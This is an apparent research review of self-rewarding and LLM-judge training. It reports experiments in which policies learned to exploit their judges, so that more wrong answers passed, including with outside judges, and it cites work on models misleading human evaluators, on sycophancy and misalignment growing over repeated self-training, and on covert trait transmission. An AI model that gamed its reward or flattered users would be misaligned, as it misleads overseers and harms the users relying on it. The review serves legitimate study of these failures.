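Zhou also ran a version that replaced the judge's verdicts with a check against the true answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's pass rate did not inflate, so the inflation came from the judge's labels rather than from DPO itself. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training than before, so the policy was not simply padding its answers.

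### The replication with Gemma

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, running it five times with different random seeds. The table shows results on 256 test questions before and after training. The last column shows how Qwen3-4B, which had no part in the training, judged the same answers from three of the runs.

| Seed | Self-judged pass rate | Accuracy | Share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B accepted |
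|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 61.7% |
| 1 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 63.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% | 34.5% → 31.0% |
| 3 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% | not tested |
| 4 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% | not tested |

The pass rate became inflated in three of the five runs, so the failure is not inevitable, but five runs are too few to say how common it is. Answers also grew longer in those three runs, unlike the accepted errors in the main experiment, and the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%.

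### Did the errors convince other judges?

Judges from other families also accepted more of the main experiment's wrong answers after training. In one run, the share accepted rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. It rose from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the policy. These judges shared no conversation history with the policy, so shared history, which mattered in the essay experiment, can't be the cause. Self-preference can't fully explain the increase either, since Gemma and Llama didn't write the answers.

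Training against several judges didn't solve the problem. When Zhou rewarded only answers that Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. People can be misled similarly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong, and that rewarding true correctness had fewer side effects.

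It is hard to confirm progress with a second judge, even a stronger one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, and used them to train policies. When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policy's training score kept rising, but its score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. When the judges reasoned first, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, but the researchers found that the policies had learned to mislead it. One of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons that GPT-4.1 judged.

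Testing a judge in advance is not enough either. The two kinds of small judge had agreed with the large model almost equally well on a fixed test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge exactly matched human labels on 80% of the small set used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% of the full set.

### Solving the problem before judging the answer

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge produce its own answer first. When the judge was told to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a 128-question subset. When it had to write down its own final answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well. On the full test set, that version accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

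A judge that solves each problem itself and accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems on its own, so it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers if the policy's answer doesn't influence its solution. It accepted 71.9% under the recompute instruction, which suggests that seeing the policy's answer did influence its solution.

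The remedy also kept the reward accurate during training. Across three runs with Qwen3-4B, the solving judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In three runs with the Gemma policy and Qwen3-4B as the solving judge, the pass rate stayed almost equal to accuracy. The reward prevented inflated pass rates in both experiments, but accuracy stayed roughly flat. The runs were short, and even training with the true answers had raised accuracy by only 3 points.

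The solving judge in the Gemma runs was far better at the problems than the policy, because it could reason at length while the policy had to answer without its usual reasoning. A judge with the policy's own abilities would repeat many of its mistakes, and rewarding answers that match the judge's would then work much like a majority reward. Zhou found a related limit when judges picked the best of 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. With Qwen3-8B as judge, solving the problem first reduced the gap between the pass rate and the true success rate from 37.8 to 22.7 points. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, solving first increased the gap from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

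A policy can learn to exploit a weak judge even when the judge has the reference answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge was given the correct answer to every GSM8K problem. The scores it gave still rose sharply during training, while the policy's test accuracy peaked early.

### A judge that stayed close to the truth

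In November 2026, a different setup gave a much better result. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics against a separate judge, which their company, FuturixAI, had built from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge outputs a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text or seeing the reference answer. It is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. To bring it closer to this, they converted each raw probability $p$ into a reward:

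$$r=\sigma\Big(1.04\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}-0.56\Big)$$

They fitted the two constants to 1,024 labeled answers from other models and then froze them. The conversion turns a raw 90% into 85% and a raw 50% into 36%.

The table compares rewards after 100 training steps. The last column shows the gap, in percentage points, between the average reward and the policy's true accuracy during training.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Reward minus true accuracy |
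|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge, same base model | 75.5% | −13 to −9 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | −6 to −4 |
| True answers | 76.9% | 0 |

The calibrated judge slightly underrated the policy throughout, and training against it worked as well as training on the true answers. Average answer length grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but it also grew to 1,049 when training on the true answers, so longer answers alone are not a sign that a policy is exploiting its judge.

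The special judge design is probably not the main reason training avoided the failure Zhou found. The ordinary judge, which took its probabilities from the model's next-token predictions, went through the same calibration procedure and didn't overrate the policy either. The 1.3-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

Other differences seem more important. Zhou's original judge was the same model as the policy, while this one was separate, fixed, about 15 times as large, and calibrated with outside labels. The policy was also less likely to make errors on this task, because it could write out its reasoning and already solved most of MATH-500. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) likewise saw policies exploit judges only on hard prompts. The first flaw the policies exploited there was one that the policy often produced and the judge often accepted.

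On hard problems, the calibrated judge became less reliable too. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on 1,758 problems that the starting model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave the answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved, to 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for training on the true answers. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10%, so the policy did not learn to exploit this overconfidence within 50 steps. These results cover only mathematics, with one run per reward, and longer training might expose further weaknesses.

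### Why an accurate reward may teach little

In the main experiment, 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all right or all wrong. The version of GRPO used there doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average. If one answer is right and earns 0.9 while seven are wrong and earn 0.1, the right answer's advantage is +0.7 and the others' are −0.1. If all eight are right and earn between 0.94 and 0.96, no advantage is larger than about 0.02, and the differences mostly reflect the judge's errors.

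Better judging can therefore help mainly in the other 43% of groups. When exactly one answer was right, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. That advantage applied to too few groups to make a clear difference to the policy.

Groups with no right answer can still be useful if the reward gives credit for partial progress. Agnihotri and Kapoor had the judge estimate where each failed solution first went wrong. If the first error is in the third of four steps, half of the solution comes before it, and the answer earns half of that, or 0.25. To check the estimates, they had the starting model finish 800 failed solutions from just before and just after the step the judge flagged. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it, while for randomly chosen steps the two rates were almost the same. Adding this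 partial credit to the true-answer reward on the hard problems gave 75.7% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% without it, a difference well within the noise.

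## Do a model's existing traits grow when it trains on its own outputs?

A model's dispositions, such as how gloomy its advice is or how readily it flatters users, have no correct answer that a program can check, as a math problem does. *Sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the most studied of these dispositions. If a policy and its judge are both sycophantic, self-rewarding training might make the policy more sycophantic each round, much as majority rewards can strengthen a popular wrong answer. Most experiments suggest that training on a model's own text isn't enough to make a trait grow. A trait usually grows only when training consistently pushes it in one direction and each round builds on the last.

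### Training on unselected text

Early work on repeated self-training used no judge or selection. *Model collapse* is the degeneration of successive models, each trained on the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, attribute it to three kinds of error: a finite sample misses rare content, a model may be too inflexible to represent its data exactly, and the training procedure adds distortions.

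Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse, but in an idealised case it doesn't favour any particular trait. Suppose a model gives an unusual answer 1% of the time, and each new model exactly copies the frequencies in 100 samples from the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the first 100 samples don't include the unusual answer, and once it is missing, no later model can recover it. Eventually only one answer remains. An answer that starts at 10% has a 10% chance of being the one that remains, so its expected share stays at 10%.

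Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text generated by the previous one. Later generations predicted real text less well and wrote some passages that the first would never have produced. The decline was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

A model's political lean grew in one experiment on news articles. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,518 American political news articles split evenly between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained each later generation on articles generated by the previous one. A classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before fine-tuning, 53.7% after training on the balanced real articles, and 67.6% six generations later, after which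 the share levelled off. Text quality declined throughout. One possible cause of the growing lean is that the models generated text deterministically. Always choosing the most likely continuation can turn a slight lean into a consistent one, whereas random sampling would preserve some of the alternatives.

Adding 10% real articles to each round prevented the decline in quality and left the right-leaning share at 41.9% in the tenth generation. In a second experiment that started from only centrist articles, adding the same proportion of real articles kept the text coherent, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The real articles were also all centrist, so they were unlikely to correct the centrist lean.

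### What selection converges to

Selecting among a model's outputs moves it toward whatever the selector rewards. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model produces $K$ candidates, a selector picks one, and the next model learns only from the picks. The selector chooses candidate $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is its reward. When $K$ is large, one round has the same effect as the reward update derived earlier, with $\beta=1$. After $t$ rounds, the result matches a single update with $\beta=1/t$, so adding rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty for leaving the starting model. If answers with some trait earn only 0.1 more reward than the others, 30 rounds multiply their odds by $e^3$, or about 20, which would raise the trait from 5%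 of answers to 51%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the starting model's own distribution, restricted to its highest-reward answers. Selection therefore cannot produce an answer that the starting model would never give. Each round's gain is at least proportional to the variance of $e^r$ across answers, so progress can slow as the answers become equally rewarding. The theorem applies to any reward, so if the selector rewards flattery, the loop converges to the most flattering answers the starting model could write.

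A preference can also favour a trait that is not among its criteria. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and selected its outputs by how confident a classifier was about them. The reward was not based on an image's class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more uneven. When two thirds of the training data was real images, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

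The theorem assumes that each new model reproduces the selected answers perfectly and that the reward stays fixed. In a self-rewarding loop, the reward can change because the policy is also the judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that change with the model and identifies drifting preferences and loss of diversity as the main risks.

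### Seven traits under repeated fine-tuning

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (May 2026) reported the broadest experiment on this question in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They trained each model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits, then trained each new version on its predecessor's outputs. The traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, mystical bliss, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and misalignment, which appeared in the examples as risky financial advice.

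GPT-4o-mini scored each version's answers to 12 test questions on two scales from 1 to 100, one for the strength of the trait and one for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above that of the seed model, the version trained on the original examples. They chose this threshold to exceed the noise in the scores.

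The supervised fine-tuning experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each round normally restarted from the initial model, so only the generated text carried over. Most traits faded or stayed constant. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 generated examples per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. More data made traits last longer but did not make them stronger. With large enough seed sets, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant for 20 rounds.

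In the second method, models trained on free-form documents, as in pretraining, instead of chat replies. Roe and colleagues tested three traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of the 270 trials met the threshold: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or declined with 50.

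The researchers reran selected settings with new random seeds to test whether growth during supervised fine-tuning was repeatable. The table shows how many reruns met the threshold with the original seed model and with a newly trained one.

| Trait | Same seed model | New seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing from the last model | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
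| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 (25.3%) | 1 of 170 (0.6%) |

The 0.6% figure partly reflects how hard it was to instil a trait with so few examples. In one case, going from 14 to 16 examples of hopelessness raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40. Many of the new seed models therefore never acquired the trait and had nothing to amplify. Once hopelessness was present, it grew in most reruns, which suggests that growth was not always due to chance, although it was rare across the settings tested.

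### Reliable growth under DPO

DPO gave different results. Roe and colleagues seeded Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 100 preference pairs whose chosen answers displayed the trait. In each later round, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. Training continued from the latest model, which also served as the reference. They varied $\beta$ from 0.025 to 0.4 and the number of pairs per round from 40 to 160.

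The lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round and became extreme in some. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment grew very little. The lucky trait still grew when the rejected answers came from the model two versions back instead of the initial model.

When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. Scores for lucky and misanthropy stayed close to the initial model's. The one exception was when the learning rate never decreased and each round used a large dataset, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second round.

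Continuing training from the last model did not by itself make traits grow. Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they trained one model on its own documents without restarting. In supervised training on hopelessness, continuing slightly changed which settings produced growth, but not the overall pattern. The reliable growth came from combining continued training with a contrast that always favoured the newer model.

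### Why continuing compounds a change

The formula for DPO's optimum, given earlier, helps explain this combination. Let $d$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of a trait above the initial model's level. The next round then works as follows:

1. The latest model writes the chosen answers and the initial model writes the rejected ones, so the trait's log-odds differ by $d$ between the two sides.
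2. DPO pushes the policy in the direction of that difference. Call the size of the push $s\,d$, where $s$ is the strength of the round.
3. If training continues from the latest model, the push adds to the existing change, giving $(1+s)\,d$. If it restarts from the initial model, the existing change is gone, and only $s\,d$ remains.

Suppose the initial model shows a trait in 5% of its answers, and seeding triples the odds. The table shows how often the trait then appears.

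| | Continuing, $s=0.5$ | Restarting, $s=0.5$ | Restarting, $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeding | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Round 1 | 21% | 8% | 32% |
| Round 2 | 38% | 6% | 81% |
| Round 3 | 68% | 6% | 99.7% |
| Round 4 | 93% | 5% | Nearly 100% |

Restarting stops growth only if $s$ is below 1. At DPO's theoretical optimum, $s$ equals $1/\beta$, which is 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1, so a trait would grow even with restarts. But these runs made a single pass through a small set of pairs and probably stopped far short of that optimum. Each round can also move the weights only a limited distance. With restarts, the policy stays within that distance of the initial model, whereas continued training can move it further each round. This fits the one exception, in which heavier training raised the trait at first but could not keep raising it.

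Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of DPO rounds that build on one another. But useful changes also build up over these rounds, and the original self-rewarding procedure trains each new model from the previous one to extend earlier gains. Limiting the rounds might therefore limit improvement along with unwanted traits.

### A self-judge has to favour the trait

The DPO result does not transfer directly to self-rewarding training, because a fixed rule, rather than a judge, chose between the answers. The rule always marked the newer model's answers as preferred, which guaranteed that training would push towards whatever set that model apart. Roe and colleagues meant the rule to represent users who consistently prefer recent models. In the standard self-rewarding loop, the current model writes both answers, so training pushes towards a trait only if the judge's choices favour it.

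The method in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* is closer to the setup of Roe and colleagues because it also contrasts recent answers with the initial model's. The judge could still reject a recent answer, but if it rarely does, any trait that training has strengthened will tend to appear more in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for growth when training maximises a reward with the usual penalty for leaving the starting policy. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers to a prompt shows the trait, training changes that share by

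$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the trait, $m_0$ is the same average over answers without it, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. The trait grows exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. Suppose 30% of the answers flatter the user, $\beta$ is 1, and the judge gives every flattering answer half a point more than the others. Then $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, and the share of flattering answers rises to 41%. If the judge instead gives them half a point less, their share falls to 21%.

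Because the formula uses exponentials, flattery can become more common even if the judge rates flattering answers lower on average. This can happen when the judge gives a few of them very high scores and $\beta$ is small. A trait's frequency changes little in one round if nearly all or almost none of the answers show it, because $p(1-p)$ is then small.

Preference training often adds little sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced three open models through their training stages using three tests of sycophancy. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, when the models sided with a user's stated opinion 80% to 92% of the time. These pipelines did not repeat preference training in a self-judging loop, so sycophancy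 could still grow over many rounds. The result does suggest that a self-rewarding loop is likely to start from a model that is already sycophantic.

Whether such a model's own judgments would favour sycophancy is an open question. The experiment on moral dilemmas showed that a self-judge can favour a style. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge's scores can also transmit a disposition to a model when that disposition is unrelated to the task.

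### Would a loss of coherence limit a subtle trait?

In experiments by Roe and colleagues, the text usually deteriorated when traits grew. In supervised training, the lucky model ended up writing mostly emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies or echoed the prompt. The researchers call this trade-off a "natural shield" because a developer would quickly notice such a model and it would be of little use.

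The protection was weaker with DPO. Coherence scores generally stayed high while the lucky trait grew, and the model's choice of next words became more varied rather than collapsing into one pattern. But sentences became much shorter, and the bliss model came to produce strings of brief reassurances. Only runs with the most aggressive settings became severely incoherent.

Even in supervised training, sycophancy could grow while the text stayed fluent. Some models praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, and never advised against it. The praise followed a repetitive template, but individual replies could look normal. Coherence therefore gives little protection against traits that can appear in well-formed answers. The 15-point threshold could also miss slow growth, since a trait that gained two points per round would still be below it after seven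 rounds.

An experiment from October 2026 is further evidence against relying on this protection. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model learns to answer as it would if it had some additional context. The models' answers were safe at first but became progressively less safe over repeated rounds. This effect was stronger in larger models. Performance on control tasks such as mathematics stayed intact, and the models' output degenerated only later. Self-distillation uses no preference pairs, so continued training can be risky outside DPO too. The researchers suggest that the context introduces a small shift, which repeated training amplifies.

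A trait can also persist without showing when each round of training restarts from a fresh copy of the model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training each fresh copy on number sequences written by its predecessor. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the first model to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. This rate of decay may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three starting models for how much usable data they produced. When they removed the default system prompt, the instructions that normally precede a conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the trait on every test prompt.

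## How have self-rewarding runs fared over several rounds?

A self-rewarding loop usually trains each new model from the last one, so both improvements and damage can build up. Most published runs are short, with two to five rounds of preference training. The standard loop has often improved a model in the first round or two, but in several runs the model then stopped improving or got worse, mainly with smaller models and on tasks with checkable answers. Modified loops have held up better, though few researchers have run them for long.

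Round numbering differs between papers. In many, $M_1$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, so $M_3$ has had only two rounds of preference training. The counts below include only preference rounds.

### The original run on Llama 2 70B

By this count, Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds. The table's win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Judging accuracy is how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did. The last three rows show accuracy on science questions, school mathematics and factual questions.

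| Measure | After fine-tuning ($M_1$) | Round 1 ($M_2$) | Round 2 ($M_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judging accuracy | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |
| GSM8K | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| Natural Questions | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |

The win rate doubled, but answers became 2.3 times as long, and this version of the win rate does not correct for length. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which. Their judgments agreed with GPT-4's, and each later model beat a fine-tuned baseline by a wider margin. That makes it less likely that the gain reflected only GPT-4's particular preferences, although people can also favour longer answers.

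Most of the improvement in judging came before the loop began. Fine-tuning on the seed judgments raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds that followed added 3 points. The test set had only 541 answers, so part of that later gain could be due to chance. Still, the judge did not get worse, even though the new training pairs contained no examples of judging.

Scores on the three question-answering benchmarks fell in both rounds, while MMLU stayed at about 69%. Yuan and colleagues expected little progress on such tests because their prompts resembled everyday requests. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose for most kinds of request, but not for mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that they tried only one setting.

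### Training the judge as well as the writer

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to keep the judge improving. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on the same kind of seed judgments, and ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers per prompt and judged each one 11 times. The researchers used the average scores to form preference pairs, as in the standard loop.

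To train the judge, the researchers picked, for each prompt, the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The same model, acting as a "meta-judge", compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and made a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-rated judgments. The first two rounds used pairs of judgments and pairs of answers, and the last two used only pairs of answers.

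They also controlled answer length. Suppose the best answer scores 5, the worst scores 3, and the control setting is 0.4. The method treats answers above 4.2 as equally good and chooses the shortest, and it treats answers below 3.8 as equally bad and rejects the longest. The standard loop used the same control with different settings. The table shows the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate and the judge's agreement with human rankings.

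| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, standard loop | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Win rate, meta-rewarding | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |
| Agreement, standard loop | 63.20% | 63.04% | 64.14% | 60.23% | 61.48% |
| Agreement, meta-rewarding | 63.20% | 57.73% | 66.64% | 63.35% | 62.96% |

The loops with and without meta-rewarding both improved in every round, and average answer length stayed close to 2,000 characters. This is some of the best evidence that a self-rewarding loop can keep working for four rounds. However, the final Arena-Hard scores were close, at 29.1% with meta-rewarding and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

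The judge's agreement with people peaked in the second round and ended where it started, while the win rate of the model's answers rose by 14 points. People wrote the answers used to test the judge, so the test may miss progress in judging the model's own text. On 170 pairs written by the original model, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 51.5% to 57.4% with meta-rewarding and to 53.0% without it, but that is too few pairs to establish a difference of that size. The policy may have kept learning from a judge of roughly constant quality.

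The meta-judge also gave the loop another bias to reinforce, a preference for higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round. Training on those preferences made the judge more generous, and its average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When nearly every answer scores close to 5, it is hard to tell from the scores which is better. The researchers name this as a limitation, along with the meta-judge's growing preference for whichever judgment came first.

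Self-judging did better in the first round than having a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model choose the pairs, ending at 27.85% compared with 24.63%. The researchers suspect that the reward model favoured long answers.

### Softening labels when successive models disagree

In *CREAM*, Wang and colleagues assume that a label is unreliable if the previous version of the model would have chosen differently. They worked mostly with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they considered too weak to judge responses when prompted to do so. Their main experiments instead use the reward implied by DPO, with the starting model as the reference.

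In each round, the policy writes five answers to a prompt, and the current and previous versions both rank them. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of answer pairs that the two versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. With $m$ as the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, the new loss for a pair is

$$-C\log\sigma(m)-(1-C)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The second term is the DPO loss with the label reversed. The derivative of the full loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-C$, so training stops changing $m$ once $\sigma(m)$ equals $C$. If $C$ is 0.92, this happens when the policy gives the chosen answer a 92% chance of beating the rejected one. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point and always trains the policy to be more certain.

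The prompts included training questions, without their answers, from five benchmarks: ARC's two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA, SIQA (which covers social situations) and GSM8K. The table shows average accuracy on those benchmarks for Llama 3. The run with a prompted judge lasted only two rounds.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
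| Standard loop, prompted judge | 80.24 | 77.62 | 77.17 | – | – | – |
| Standard loop, DPO-implied reward | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

The standard loop with the implied reward gained less than a point on GSM8K, then lost more in each round than in the one before, ending at 59.3%, down from 78.4%. Convergence theorems like the one in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* do not rule out such a fall, because they concern confidence rather than accuracy. The implied reward may make the problem worse. It favours whichever answer earlier training has made relatively more likely, so each round tends to push further in the same direction.

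Weaker models declined sooner. After two rounds of the standard loop, Llama 2 7B fell from 49.35 to 40.08 and Llama 2 13B fell from 55.41 to 49.33. With CREAM, they rose slightly from the same starting scores, to 50.51 and 57.46.

The decline may have causes other than self-generated labels. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 with a separate reward model, helped by the benchmarks' true answers, and its average score fell from 83.09 in the first round to 82.12 in the second. Training more gently, by multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25, helped a little. It gave an average of 81.32 after two rounds, about two points below CREAM.

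It is unclear how much CREAM benefits from identifying unreliable labels. It applies one average value of $C$ to every pair, so it does not single out the doubtful ones. A variant that used a separate value for each prompt did worse, scoring 82.24 after two rounds. The first round has no earlier reward to compare with, so CREAM compares the current ranking with the starting model's plain log-likelihoods. The average $C$ in that round was 0.39, which gives the reversed label more weight than the original. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points, so the improvement does not seem to come from following the model's own ranking.

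### Labelling with the reward that DPO leaves behind

The DICE method uses the implied reward from the start. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) began with two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, so the first round's reward carried information from outside labels. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair.

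Without a length penalty, the answers chosen with this reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character and tuned it to bring the average difference close to zero. They also filled half of each training set with the original UltraFeedback pairs to stop the policy from forgetting what it had learned from them.

The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates over two rounds.

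| Starting model | Labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Prompted judge | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | DICE | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% |
| Zephyr 7B | Prompted judge | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% |
| Zephyr 7B | DICE | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% |

Most of the gain in the first round came from the length penalty. Without the old pairs, Zephyr scored 13.32% with no penalty and 18.88% with it. Adding the old pairs raised this only to 19.03%. The implied reward also ranked Zephyr's answers fairly well. It matched GPT-4o's preferences on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data.

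Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval scores to choose $\beta$ for each method, so these results are somewhat favourable to all of them. They report no further improvement after three iterations. The contrast with the decline in the CREAM experiments suggests that an implied reward can be useful for a short time if the model has learned good preferences from an outside source and response length is controlled.

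### Requiring two internal signals to agree

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's prompted judge and its implied reward often disagree, and they designed a training method to reduce the disagreement. At each step, the method uses both signals to estimate which of two answers is better. One part of the loss pulls the two estimates together whenever either has a confidence above 70%. The ordinary DPO loss applies only to pairs where both signals favour the same answer. The method also averages the judge's judgments over two prompts and both orders of the answers, and it penalises length in later rounds.

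They ran three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 4,000 prompts per round. The standard loop shows how misleading an uncorrected win rate can be.

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop, win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Standard loop, corrected for length | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| Standard loop, answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |
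| Agreement method, corrected for length | 22.06% | 28.81% | 34.83% | 35.02% |

The standard loop's raw win rate rose in every round, but its length-corrected win rate had lost almost all of the first round's gain by the third. Yuan and colleagues reported only raw win rates, and their model's answers grew even more in proportion, so their second round might also have looked less impressive after length correction.

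The agreement method did much better, but nearly stopped improving in its third round. On the weaker base version of Mistral-7B, it was still improving at the end, rising from 10.81% to 24.92% over three rounds, while the standard loop finished at 10.74%, where it began. Accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed with any of the methods, so the improvement seems to be in how the models answer everyday requests. The standard loop also lacked the length penalty and the averaging over several judging prompts, so agreement between signals can't explain the whole difference.

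### Why agreement cannot expose a shared error

CREAM compares two versions of one model, and Zhou and colleagues compare two signals within one model. Both methods can catch a label that depends on chance, because a second ranking will often differ, but they can't catch a mistake that both rankings make.

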